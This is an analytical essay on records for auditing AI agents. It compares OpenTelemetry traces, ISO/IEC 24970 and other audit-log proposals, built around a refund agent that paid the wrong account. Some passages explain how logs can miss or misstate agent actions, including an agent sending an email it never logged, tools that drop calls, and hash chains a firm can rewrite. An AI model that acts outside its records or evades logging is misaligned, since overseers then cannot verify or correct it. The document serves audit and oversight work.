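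Storing the text elsewhere is therefore the most promising option for a regulator. OpenTelemetry advises recording tools to call the upload code whether or not sampling keeps the span, so the text can survive even if the span does not. However, that code may also change the messages, for example to remove card numbers, and a tool that also records them on the span should record the changed version. The stored text may therefore not be what the model saw. There is also no standard way yet to write the reference from the span to the stored text. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's page had only a "TODO" for this. An outsider could read the standard fields in any firm's spans, but would have to learn each firm's own system to find the text.

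### Systems that build governance on traces

Several research groups have built systems that try to turn traces into evidence for compliance. These systems are the best available guide to whether the idea works, although none has been rigorously tested.

*Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) stays closest to the existing standard. It describes a commercial product from Algen.AI, where all the authors work. The product records ordinary OpenTelemetry spans and adds labels that link them to articles of the EU AI Act, such as Article 12 on logging and Article 14 on human oversight. It also adds hashes of the model's input and output, which are short fingerprints that let anyone with the original text check that it matches without the span having to contain it. Traccia also reports model calls that ran without a guardrail, meaning a check that blocks or flags unsafe requests. Compliance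 staff can record their reviews of flagged traces and export everything as one file.

Naik and colleagues demonstrate Traccia on a loan-approval assistant, which the Act would treat as high-risk. The example shows that one set of traces can feed logging, review and incident records, but it includes no measurements, such as how many guardrails Traccia misses, and doesn't test whether an auditor could use the exported file. The only other evidence is a comparison with eight rival products, mostly on features that Traccia was built to have. The labels in the traces also depend on the deployer, who in the example declares the system high-risk in a line of code at startup. Traccia measures every later span against that declaration, so if the deployer gets the risk level wrong, the traces will repeat the error.

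Traccia's retention rules also complicate the argument that regulators can use data firms already keep. Traccia stores review and incident records in a separate database, but deletes raw traces on a schedule that depends on the customer's billing plan. A firm on a cheap plan could still have the note approving a decision after the trace of that decision has been deleted.

*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) describes a system that adds fields to spans to record how sensitive the data in each step is, which jurisdiction the data falls under, and which agents have already handled it. The system signs each span, checks it against 25 rules and chooses one of five responses, from letting the agent continue to cutting off its access to tools.

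The system was tested on five agents that process online orders containing European customers' personal data. Each of ten runs contained 25 planted violations among 500 operations. The violations included moving data out of the EU and using it without consent. The system stopped 98.3% of the 250 violations before the operation finished, so about four got through. The figure was 27.1% for plain OpenTelemetry traces with a dashboard and between 76.8% and 89.4% for three other enforcement systems.

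The comparison systems didn't have the field that records which agents had handled the data, and some violations are hard to detect without it. Suppose an order agent passes a customer's address to a shipping agent, which passes it to an analytics agent in the US. Each handover can look harmless, and only the whole chain shows that the data left the EU. The result is therefore weak evidence that Pathak and Jain's system would beat a rival with the same information. It is better evidence for regulating through existing telemetry standards, because it suggests that adding a few fields to ordinary spans can expose problems that the standard fields don't reveal. But Pathak and Jain chose the violations, all of known types, and they acknowledge that they don't know how the system would do against an agent that adapted to it.

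They report a higher figure, 99.7%, from 12,000 traces in which problems arose naturally. The system missed about 37 violations, which is 0.3% of 12,000, so they seem to have calculated the rate over all traces, including those with no violation to prevent. If 5% of the traces had contained a violation, as in the first test, the prevention rate would be about 94%.

Pathak and Jain measure a median delay of 127 milliseconds between the end of a span and the system's response. That may be quick enough to stop the next agent in a chain from passing data on, but it would be too late to stop the refund, because the payment company has already paid by the time span 5 ends.

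AI Trust OS addresses an earlier problem: nobody can ask for the traces of an agent they don't know exists. Bandara and colleagues' system reads traces from two monitoring products, LangSmith and Datadog, and compares the sources of those traces with the firm's official list of AI systems. It adds any source that isn't on the list and asks someone to review it. The system relies on the same idea of reusing data that engineers already collect, although it isn't built on OpenTelemetry's agent conventions, which the paper mentions only as future work.

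The test was a single run in April 2026 on one workspace, called Acme Financial Services, with eight connected services. It found an undeclared model in live use, a custom classifier with no documented owner or training data, but by checking the cloud provider's inventory of models, not by reading traces. The test had no independent count of the AI systems in the workspace, so we don't know how many the method missed. A search of traces would miss any agent that nobody has set up to emit telemetry, and agents that developers set up informally seem especially likely to emit none.

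Together, these systems make it plausible that OpenTelemetry spans can carry regulatory fields, and the engineering looks fairly easy. But none of the tests involved a regulator, an auditor or a real dispute, so they provide almost no evidence that the records would be good enough for the people who would have to rely on them.

### Where ordinary traces fall short

Experience in finance suggests that today's records are not good enough. US lenders that turn down an application generally have to give the applicant specific reasons in an adverse-action notice. A practitioner study of agents in regulated finance found that none of the agent frameworks in its deployment natively produced a record for each decision that was fit for these notices.

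The conventions help explain that result. A span describes an operation, such as a model call, but a lender has to explain a decision, which may depend on several operations and perhaps a human review days later. No attribute in the table records where a decision begins, its outcome or the factors that led to it. Traccia's loan example has a similar gap. The extra fields identify the model, the session and the risk class, but the reasons for a refusal would have to come from the model's own text, if the firm kept it. That text might not accurately reflect what led to the answer.

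The missing field for who authorised an action is part of a broader criticism in TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*. TinyFish, itself a vendor, argues that the conventions suit a developer who wants to find out which build of an agent failed, while an auditor would also ask what limits the agent was under and whether it stayed within them. In the refund example, an investigator could learn that version 2.4.0 of `refund-assistant` called the payment tool, but not whether anyone at the retailer had approved refunds of €180 without a human check.

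### A regulatory profile

Supporters of existing standards reasonably reply that a regulator doesn't have to accept the defaults. It could publish a profile, a short document that narrows an existing standard's options for a particular use. The profile would make some optional fields mandatory and add a few new ones. Firms would keep their libraries and monitoring tools, and regulators would get a fixed minimum set of fields. This is easier because OpenTelemetry has decided to let outside organisations publish their own conventions on top of the central ones.

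For an agent like the retailer's, the profile would need at least the following:

| What an investigator needs to know | Fields | Position in the April 2026 conventions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which agent ran | Agent ID, name and version | Conditionally required |
| Which model answered, and where | Responding model, server address | Recommended |
| Which conversation it belonged to | Conversation ID | Conditionally required |
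| What the model received and returned | Instructions, input and output messages | Opt-in |
| What else the agent could have done | Tool definitions | Opt-in |
| What it did | Tool name, call ID, arguments and result | Recommended or opt-in |
| Where the full text is | Reference to stored content, with a hash | No agreed format |
| Who allowed the action, and within what limits | Authorising person or role, limit, expiry date | No field |
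| Whom it affected | Pseudonymous ID of the customer or applicant | No field |
| What was decided, and why | Decision ID, outcome, main reasons, any human review | No field |
| Which rules applied to the data | Data type, jurisdiction, agents that had handled it | No field; Pathak and Jain supply a version |

The profile would also have to name the version of the conventions it was based on, since they are not yet stable.

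Most of the upper rows would take little work to implement. A developer can give an agent a version number in one line of code, and most recording tools already support the opt-in fields. Recording content would take more work, and a sensible profile would probably require firms to store it separately and only for certain kinds of action. For example, a regulator might want the full text behind a refused loan but not behind every question about opening hours.

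The rows without existing fields are harder because the firm may not have the information. If the retailer never decided how large a refund the agent could make, a mandatory field for the limit would be left empty or filled with a made-up number. Supporters might welcome the requirement because the retailer would have to set a limit before launching the agent. But the regulator would then be regulating how the retailer manages its agent, and the telemetry format would be a small part of that work.

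A profile also can't ensure that the values are right. Software can check that every agent span has a version, but it would accept `1.0.0` on every release. Similarly, the provider name is already required but may still identify the wrong company.

The argument about neglect is weaker for a profile than for ordinary telemetry, because engineers look after the data they use, and they have little use for the fields a regulator would have to add. They use tool names, delays and error codes, but seldom need the name of the manager who approved a refund limit. If that field went blank after an update, the dashboards would still work and nobody might notice, just as with a separate compliance log. Combining compliance records with telemetry would still have some value, because engineers would notice if the whole pipeline failed, and a program could reject spans with missing fields.

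## The case for a separate audit-record standard

Adding fields to a trace doesn't change what a firm may do with it afterwards. The retailer's engineers can delete last month's traces to save money, keep one in a hundred, or strip a field from all of them. None of this would be misconduct, because the traces exist to help engineers find faults. Supporters of a separate audit-record standard want rules that make a firm keep records used as evidence for a set time and protect them from later changes. They also want each record to describe a decision and who had the authority to make it, not just an operation.

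Ordinary logs are weakest at recording an agent's authority to act. According to one proposal for an audit architecture, posted to the IETF (the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards), existing audit tools capture isolated events but don't consistently show who delegated a task, what the user intended or how the agent's permissions changed. For critical systems such as power grids, *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists tamper-evident logs, versioned policies and clear lines of responsibility among the requirements for accountability.

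In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) distinguishes proof that a firm followed its process from evidence for judging whether the process was adequate to the risk. Solozobov argues that as automated systems get faster and more opaque, firms keep producing the proof while the evidence gets worse. A firm can then pass its compliance checks and still be unable to explain a failure.

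### What ISO/IEC 24970 contains

The most advanced candidate for such a standard is ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC are writing jointly. It covers AI systems in general, not only agents. Voting on the main draft closed in February 2026. Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the text had reached the final-draft stage by early June. It was at final ballot in late August. The details below come from the November 2025 draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and from expert summaries of it, so some wording may have changed since.

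The draft groups the events that should trigger a log entry under three headings:

| Trigger | Events in the draft | What it might mean for the refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operation | Software errors, outlier inputs, potential attacks, user requests and their outcomes | The customer's complaint and the €180 refund each get an entry |
| Automated monitoring | Adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, model drift | A program notices that refunds to recipients' accounts have doubled |
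| Human oversight | Interventions by users or operators | A manager stops the agent from paying refunds |

The draft defines a software error as an erroneous result from using a software product. That is broader than OpenTelemetry's "Error" status because it seems to cover a refund to the wrong account. But a mistake can trigger an entry only if something detects it, and nothing in the retailer's system detected this one.

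A clause on log content separates required from recommended information. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrotechnical association VDE, logs must capture error codes, severity, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps, along with timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. This looks a lot like debugging data. The summary does not mention recording who authorised an action, information that is also missing from telemetry.

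The rules on storage and access are closer to what an audit-record standard would need. As VDE describes them, a firm should keep logs long term only if it needs them for legal or regulatory purposes, and those logs need persistent storage and secure backups. A governance scheme determines who can read, write or delete entries. Third parties can have access only if they hold the necessary permissions and can guarantee that they will keep the logs secure and delete them when no longer needed. OpenTelemetry's conventions deal with naming, so they contain no similar rules on storage or access.

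### No fixed schema

ISO/IEC 24970 does not prescribe a log format. Entries can be anything from structured data to screenshots, and the example data structure in Annex A is informative, meaning that firms don't have to follow it. Firms also choose which events to log based on their own risk assessments, and must explain their criteria in their technical documentation.

Suppose two retailers run the same refund agent. Retailer A writes a structured entry for every refund, with a field called `dest_account`. Retailer B judges small refunds low-risk, so it logs only those above €500, as free text. Both might comply with the standard. Each has to document its log structures, so an investigator with enough time could read either firm's logs. But no single search would work on both, and a count of misdirected refunds would make Retailer A look worse only because it recorded more. The standard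 would not give authorities the shared vocabulary that OpenTelemetry offers.

The standard's early backers wanted more than this. BSI's *AI system logging*, the page where Britain's standards body invited comments on the European proposal, promised "machine-readable schemas" and suggested publishing an open-source library alongside the text. In October 2024 the committee in charge, ISO/IEC SC 42 (2024), settled on requirements plus guidance on a supporting information model. The narrower scope is defensible because the same standard has to suit a medical scanner, a credit scorer and a customer-service agent, and any schema that fitted all of them would probably contain little beyond a timestamp and an identifier.

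The flexibility also makes audit logs harder to distinguish from telemetry. ISO/IEC's draft includes observability platforms among the systems that can do the logging and gives telemetry as an example of continuous logging. A firm could therefore try to meet the standard with OpenTelemetry spans, provided it added suitable rules on retention, access and protection.

### The European companion

A European draft standard, prEN 18229-1, connects ISO/IEC 24970 to the AI Act, because the international standard was not written around one law. According to Leon Smith, this split is deliberate, with the international text supplying the technical foundation and the European one fitting it to the regulation. The European draft cites ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, which makes some or all of the international standard's content part of the draft's requirements. If the European Commission later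 cites prEN 18229-1 in the EU's Official Journal, firms that follow it will be presumed to meet the matching parts of the Act.

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) released its draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) for public enquiry in May 2026, and the enquiry ended on 20 August. The draft's catalogue entry gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. A firm that waited for the final text would have only about six months to build its logging before the logging duties start to apply to Annex III systems.

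The draft repeats the purposes in Article 12 and groups the events to log by purpose. The provider must decide how much traceability its system needs based on the kind of harm the system could cause. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the provider must arrange for logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This could be much longer than the Act's six-month minimum, because people harmed by an automated system may not find out for years.

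CEN also treats the absence of an expected change as an event. If the retailer's rules required a manager to approve a refund and no manager did, the missing approval could be an event to log. Ordinary tracing has no natural place for it, since a span records an operation that software started.

In other respects the draft is less ambitious. A note defines traceability, in the context of Article 12, as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning for an authority or provider to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The refund agent's logs might pass that test, because version 2.4.0 was meant to pay refunds and it paid one. The draft's definition of harm covers injury to health and interference with fundamental rights, but covers property damage only when it can lead to one of those. Even if the refund agent were high-risk,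 the buyer's missing €180 would probably not count as harm.

### Two internet drafts

Other groups have tried to specify records specifically for agents. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format with eleven mandatory fields. These identify the record, agent, agent version and session, give the time, describe the action and its outcome, assign a "trust level" for how well the agent has proved its identity, and link the record to the previous one. Each record also has one of seven action types, such as `tool_call`, `decision`, `delegation` and `escalation`, which covers an agent handing a case to a human.

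The July 2026 draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, approaches the problem from a security perspective. They work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, and their draft is mainly about how agents prove who they are and get permission to act. It introduced a model called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). The draft calls observability "a security control, not solely an operational feature" and requires audit events to record at least seven items. Besides those in the table below, they are a timestamp with an identifier for matching records, any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any later withdrawal of access and its cause.

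| What an investigator would ask about the refund | Agent Audit Trail | AIMS, July 2026 text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which agent acted? | Agent ID and version | Authenticated agent ID |
| On whose behalf? | No field for the user | The user or system that delegated the task, if any |
| What did it try to do? | Tool name and a hash of the parameters | Tool or resource, and the action requested |
| Did anything permit it? | Outcome can be "denied"; optional reference to a policy | Authorisation decision |
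| Which account received the €180? | Only inside the hash | Not among the minimum items |
| How does the firm protect the record? | Hash chain, optional signatures | Must be tamper-evident, with no method specified |

AIMS does better on authority because it would show whose request the agent was acting on and that the retailer's system allowed the payment. Neither format would let an investigator read the destination account. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in audit records for privacy reasons, and a firm that wants to keep the text "for debugging" must store it in a separate system. An investigator who already suspected account 7730 could rebuild the exact request, hash it and compare the result with the record. But to explain why the agent chose that account, the investigator would still need the separate store, which is roughly the content capture that telemetry already offers.

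The two drafts have quite different standing. Anyone can post an internet draft to the IETF. Each draft expires within six months and carries a notice that it should be cited only as a work in progress. The Agent Audit Trail is an individual draft by someone at a company called CyberSecAI. The IETF's tracker listed no working group for it, and it was due to expire on 29 September 2026. Although it is formatted like a standard, posting it to the IETF gave it no more authority than a blog post.

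AIMS has got further. By September, the IETF's working group on software identity had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change a great deal. At the group's June meeting, one participant gave AIMS "a definite yes" but said it felt like a "shopping list of standards" (IETF minutes, 2026). *Assembly Required*, an IDPro article by an AIMS co-author, partly supports that view, saying that the field has "an assembly gap", not a standards gap. AIMS leaves compliance criteria out of scope, so a regulator would have to write those.

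### What Article 12(2) requires

Sharif's case for a new format rests partly on a misreading of the AI Act. As VDE sets out, Article 12(2) gives only the purposes that the logs must serve, such as detecting risks and monitoring a system after sale. Sharif says it specifies that logging capabilities "shall conform to recognized standards or common specifications", but the article doesn't mention standards. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did contain a similar sentence, which was already gone from the November 2022 text that BSI quotes.

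Sharif also treats the requirement to record the period of each use as general, when it applies only to remote biometric identification. Both errors exaggerate the legal need for the format. A firm relying on the draft might believe the law requires it to adopt a recognised logging standard, when under the Act it could design its own logs and show that they serve the article's purposes.

### How a hash chain works

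The legal errors don't affect Sharif's mechanism for detecting changes, which is a standard one. A hash function, which produces the kind of fingerprint that Traccia adds to spans, gives an unrelated result if even one digit of the text changes, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software computes each record's hash from the record's content together with the previous record's hash. Here are four records of the refund, with invented hashes cut to four characters (real ones have 64):

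| Record | Content | Previous hash | Hash of content and previous hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Customer asks for €180 back | None | `3fa1` |
| 2 | Order lookup returns 2214 and 7730 | `3fa1` | `9c07` |
| 3 | Agent requests refund to 7730 | `9c07` | `e25b` |
| 4 | Payment tool returns "paid" | `e25b` | `71d8` |

An investigator checks the chain by recomputing each record's hash, starting at record 1, and comparing it with the value stored in the next record. Suppose somebody at the retailer later changes 7730 to 2214 in record 3. Its hash becomes, say, `05ac`, but record 4 still contains `e25b`, so the check fails there. If somebody deletes record 2, the check fails at record 3 because it contains `9c07`, but the record now before it hashes to `3fa1`. Swapping two records or inserting a new one also breaks the chain.

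No later record contains the hash of record 4, the last in the chain, so the retailer could change or remove that record without breaking the chain. More seriously, the retailer could change record 3, put its new hash into record 4 and recompute record 4's hash, which would make the chain consistent again. The hash function is public and fast, so an ordinary computer could quickly rewrite even millions of records. A hash chain that only the retailer holds would therefore expose an edit only if the retailer failed to recompute the affected hashes.

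The remedy is a checkpoint. When record 4 is complete, the retailer sends `71d8` to someone outside the firm, such as a regulator, an insurer or a timestamping service, who stores it with the date. If the retailer later rewrites record 3, the chain will no longer end in `71d8`, and the outsider can show that the records changed after that date. The outsider doesn't need to see any customer data. But a checkpoint can't recover the original text, and it covers only the records that came before it. A retailer that sends one every night can still rewrite that day's records before sending it. A checkpoint also doesn't help if a record was false when the agent's software wrote it, or if the software never wrote the record.

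Sharif's closing record for each session includes a single hash that can serve as a checkpoint, but the draft recommends storing it in a separate system and does not require this. The optional signatures are a weaker substitute. They stop a storage company or an intruder from forging records, because only the holder of the agent's private key can sign. But the retailer runs the agent, so it can probably get the key and sign the rewritten records.

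Data protection law also lets customers ask a firm to erase their data, and erasing a record breaks the chain. Sharif's solution is a "tombstone", a stub that replaces the deleted record and stores its old hash so that the next record still verifies. Suppose the retailer replaces record 3 with a tombstone, citing an erasure request. An investigator would learn that a tool call used to be there, but not what it was. The tombstone also splits the chain, because record 4 now depends only on the old hash copied into the stub, and no record contains a hash of the stub itself. The retailer could rewrite records 1 and 2, adjust the stub to match, and still pass the draft's verification steps. An investigator could detect this with the session hash only if someone outside the retailer had kept it.

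### Records built around decisions and finished work

A hash chain can protect any records, including ordinary spans, so it doesn't settle what a record should describe. Solozobov proposes that each record describe a decision. The Decision Event Schema has six groups of properties: the decision's context, its logic, its boundary with other systems, indicators of its quality, any human override, and its timing. The schema has three levels of detail, so a firm can keep full records of some decisions and lightweight ones of others.

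The schema comes from work on fraud detection, where it fits well. In Solozobov's example, a transaction gets a risk score of 0.72 and passes because the threshold for review is 0.75. If the transaction turns out to be fraudulent, an investigator has to work out whether the model scored it badly or the threshold was wrong for that type of transaction. The investigator needs the score, the threshold and the rule in one record to do this, but an ordinary log might show only "approved".

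Agents fit the schema much less well. Solozobov rated four kinds of system on whether they could fill in the six groups. Simple rule engines could fill in five because of how they are built, while agentic systems could fill in none as they stand. The ratings are one researcher's judgment using their own schema, not a test on real systems, but the reasoning is persuasive. An agent's decision can be spread over many steps and several companies. The choice of account 7730, for instance, could depend on the order system, the retailer's instructions and the model. Someone at the retailer would still have to decide which of these to record in a field for "the decision".

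Kainan and Hershman (2026), who work at the software company JFrog, avoid some of this in *Agentic process evidence* by organising records around a finished piece of work. Their main example is code. When an agent's changes become a commit (a saved change to a program), the system produces a signed statement identifying the commit, the tools and models involved, and a person accountable for the result. The statement also cites the log of each contributing agent session, with its hash. For the refund, the piece of work would be the support case. An investigator would start from the ticket number and find the accountable manager and all the relevant logs, even if three agents had worked on the case over a week.

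They also propose that the company's release system refuse any code without a valid statement. This partly addresses the worry that firms neglect compliance logs, because if the logging broke, developers would be unable to ship code and would find out the same day. The check is harder to apply to refunds, since the money has gone before the case closes, although a payment system could in principle refuse requests that arrive without a record.

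Kainan and Hershman describe the design but don't report on its use. They acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't show that the statement is true or includes every relevant fact, and that the signed format doesn't prevent a firm from deleting the statement.

### One log or two

An obvious objection to a separate standard is that firms would have to run two logging systems. ISO/IEC acknowledges in its introduction that even one adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down. Two logs can also become inconsistent. If an update renames the refund tool in the traces but not in the audit records, or an error stops one of the logs for an afternoon, the retailer's records will not match. An investigator would have to work out which log to believe, and the engineers would probably have maintained only one of them.

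Supporters can reply that the audit records don't need a separate source. A program could read the trace, pick out the spans for important actions such as payments, copy their fields into audit records, chain those records and send a checkpoint to an outsider. The retailer would record each of these actions once and store it twice, under different rules. Kainan and Hershman's design is similar because its signed statements cite logs that the agent's software already keeps. The extra I/O and storage would also be modest if the retailer kept audit records only for payments, not for every question about delivery times.

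This reply seems right about cost and mostly right about drift, but it makes the audit record depend on the trace. If the retailer keeps one trace in a hundred and derives its audit records from those traces, it will have records for about one refund in a hundred. If content capture is off, no later step can recover the destination account. And if a program redacts or reformats the records before they are hashed, the hash chain will protect the altered version. The retailer would therefore have to create the audit record before sampling, as close as possible to when the agent acts, and capture the relevant content for those actions.

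A derived audit record would also need data that no trace contains. Spans can supply the order of the steps, but the system that grants permissions has to supply whether the agent was allowed to pay €180 and who allowed it. AIMS is useful here because it requires a record when that system grants or denies permission. The audit record could join that entry to the payment span through their shared identifier, as long as the retailer had set a limit for the permission system to enforce.

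## The case against relying on records kept by the regulated firm

Whether the retailer keeps telemetry, audit records or both, its own software writes them. The retailer decides which tools emit spans, which traces to keep and where to send them, and those choices also affect any audit records derived from the traces. Critics of relying on such records accept that they are useful. A refund to account 7730 in the retailer's trace is decent evidence that the agent requested one, but the lack of any other refund in the trace is poor evidence that there wasn't one, because the same software could have left it out. Regulators often need to establish that something didn't happen, for instance that an agent never paid anyone without approval.

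Current agent software does little to meet this objection. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model search the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for any record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. The model found none. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only a log that the framework itself writes. A second model, from another company, also found none, though it gave one framework partial credit.

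### What a checkable claim has to specify

Firms make broad claims about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim like this until it specifies four things:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it and who writes each one, all of which the auditor must be able to obtain
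- the rule for reaching a verdict

The firm and the auditor have to settle all four before the auditor reaches a verdict. Zhao adapts the idea from accountancy, where, before accepting such work, auditors ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can get the evidence. The retailer might replace "our agent only refunds the buyer" with "every refund the agent requested in October went to the account that paid for the order, under version 3 of our refund policy". It would also have to name the records, such as the payment company's transactions and the order database.

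The auditor can then reach one of three verdicts. The claim is "contradicted" if the records establish that even one action broke the policy. If the breach is a missing item, such as an approval, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is "supported" only if evidence shows that the records captured every action and that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

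In *Auditable Agents*, which Zhao builds on, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove that nobody can decide whether an agent complied with a policy if a field the policy depends on is missing from all the relevant records, however many events the firm logged. A million refund spans can't show whether the agent paid the right people if none of them records the destination account.

### Four emails

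Zhao illustrates the method with a hypothetical firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them out. The firm says that a person approves every external email. The checkable version of this claim covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, under version 3 of a policy called P-7. For the claim to hold, a signed-in person must have approved a grant before each email was sent. A grant is a permission that names the recipient and contains a hash of the attachment.

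Three systems keep relevant records. The agent writes its own log, the authorisation server logs the grants it issues, and the mail gateway logs deliveries. Every external email has to pass through the gateway.

The agent's log lists a grant for the email labelled `tx-19`. The authorisation server recorded a user approving that grant at 10:02:11, for the same recipient and attachment. The gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later, and the hash it computed for the attachment matched. These three separately written records show that the email complied with P-7.

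The agent sent the email `tx-23` to a press address, and the gateway delivered it. The agent's log contains a confirmation under the user's account, from the agent's own chat window, but no grant. The authorisation server's log, which is complete for the period, has no grant covering the email either. A click in the agent's interface is not a grant, so the email broke the policy, although the user may have meant to send it. This one violation also contradicts the claim about March as a whole.

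For `tx-31`, the agent's log includes no grant and lacks the identifier that would link the email to other records. The firm also lost the authorisation server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The lost log might have contained a grant, so Zhao says reporting a violation would be an error. The verdict on this email is "undecidable", and losing the log is itself a record-keeping failure.

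The gateway recorded four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. That log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. The agent may have sent the extra email without logging it, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Nobody can say whether the agent broke the policy until another record, such as a gateway entry that identifies the sending program, shows who sent the email.

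All three systems belong to the same firm. Zhao treats the agent and the team that runs it as the audited party and counts the teams behind the other two systems as outsiders, which suits an internal audit. But a regulator investigating the whole firm would have to treat all three logs as the firm's own, and would need a record from outside the firm, such as one from the recipient's mail provider.

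### Why a firm's own log can't support the claim

Zhao's impossibility results all rest on one observation. If two different sequences of events in March would leave the auditor with identical records, and the claim is true in one but false in the other, the auditor can't tell which happened. Either "supported" or "contradicted" could be wrong, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

From this, Zhao derives three conditions that the evidence must meet before an auditor can support a claim about an agent. One is coverage by an independent record. If a person approved every email the agent sent in March, the agent's log would be the same as if the agent had also sent one unapproved email without logging it. An auditor therefore can't use that log alone to justify marking the claim that every email was approved as "supported". A complete gateway log would distinguish the two cases because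 it would include the extra email.

Each approval must also cover the arguments of the action, such as an email's recipient. If the authorisation server recorded only that a manager had approved "one email", the manager could have approved a message to the firm's lawyer while the agent sent one to a journalist, and the records would be the same. Similarly, a manager's approval of a €180 refund is weak evidence unless it specifies the account.

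The remaining condition is completeness, which Zhao separates from integrity. Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints protect the integrity of the entries a firm has submitted, but if the agent sends an email without logging it, those entries don't change and the log still verifies. When Dai and colleagues made an agent's software write 28 false records, the software's own hash chain verified all of them.

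These proofs are short and follow almost by definition from Zhao's assumptions, which are fairly generous. Zhao assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that the independent writers accurately record everything that passes through them. Meeting the three conditions may still not be enough in practice, for example if the agent can send email by a route that avoids the gateway. Zhao acknowledges this and hasn't tested the method on real records.

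The results only rule out using the firm's own records to support claims about "every" action, so those records still have a large role. One authentic email and a complete log of grants can be enough to contradict such a claim. A firm's log can be good evidence against the firm, since few firms would invent an entry that showed them breaking their own policy.

### What sampling leaves out

An honest firm may also discard most of its traces to save money. According to Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Sampling*, a monitoring vendor's guide, OpenTelemetry's software keeps every trace by default, so a firm that samples has chosen to. The guide's quick-start setting keeps 10% of traces. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* says that in high-volume systems, a sample of 1% or less can often represent the rest very accurately.

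That is reasonable advice for engineers, who mostly want to know how a system usually behaves, but an investigator usually wants particular traces. Suppose n traces are relevant to an investigation and the retailer keeps each trace independently with probability p. It discards all n with probability (1 − p)^n, so it keeps at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. It keeps all n with probability p^n.

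If the agent sent three refunds to the wrong account and the retailer keeps 10% of its traces, the chance that at least one of the three survives is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The chance that all three survive is 0.1%. The table gives the results for other rates:

| Share of traces kept | Chance of keeping at least one of three | Chance of keeping all three | Wrong refunds needed for a 95% chance of keeping at least one |
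| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3% | 0.0001% | 299 |
| 10% | 27% | 0.1% | 29 |
| 50% | 88% | 12.5% | 5 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The last column shows why a sample with no errors proves little about the rest of the traces. If the retailer keeps 10% of its traces and none of them contains a wrong refund, the traces it discarded could easily have contained 20.

A sample is much better for estimating rates. If 200 of 10,000 refunds went to the wrong account, a 10% sample would contain about 20 of them, and a regulator could estimate the error rate at roughly 2%. But that estimate does not help a customer whose refund is not in the sample.

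The retailer could also choose which traces to keep after each task ends, a practice called tail sampling. Common rules keep every trace of a task that had an error or took unusually long. Neither rule would keep the trace of the refund to account 7730, which finished at normal speed without an error. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (2022), a paper on tracing rare faults, describes a similar problem for engineers, who may have very few traces of the unusual behaviour they need to study.

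A sampling rule based on the type of action would work better. An example in OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, the specification for its recording software, keeps every checkout, drops routine health checks and keeps 10% of everything else. The retailer could similarly keep every trace in which the agent might call `issue_refund`. OpenTelemetry suggests avoiding sampling where regulation prohibits dropping data, unless the firm can send the traces left out of the sample to cheap storage. Sampling is therefore fairly easy to fix for actions that a regulator knows are important, but it remains a problem for actions that nobody thought to list.

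A complete record is even less likely when several firms sample. If the retailer, the model company and the payment company each independently keep 10% of traces, all three will have kept their records of a given refund only 0.1% of the time. In a newer OpenTelemetry method, each firm uses random digits in the shared trace identifier to decide which traces to keep, so firms that sample at the same rate keep the same traces. This method is still in development, according to the specification, and works only if all three firms use the same identifier.

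### Records that go missing by accident

Firms also lose records they meant to keep. Under OpenTelemetry's specification, finished spans wait in a queue that holds 2,048 by default, and the software drops any that arrive when the queue is full. It must also drop any batch of spans that it fails to export. Both kinds of loss seem most likely when a system is overloaded or partly broken, which may be when an investigator most needs the record. For example, an agent stuck in a loop could fill the queue by issuing thousands of refunds.

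Some actions never produce a record. If a developer gives the agent a new tool without adding recording code, calls to that tool may not appear in the trace. Dai and colleagues found a subtler case in SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. When the model asked for several tool calls at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one similar reason, it left out tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the records still looked complete. Such gaps were less common across the whole study, where 33 of the 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader. Nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

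Broken trace links are another common cause. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the systems behind a major short-video platform and classified 673 of 1,133 services as having at least one break. The requests still succeeded, so ordinary tests didn't reveal the problem. An outsider would also struggle to tell a broken trace from a normal one. Of 1,088 inspected calls that seemed to belong to no request, only 15.6% had lost their link. More than half were background work or calls that developers had deliberately separated.

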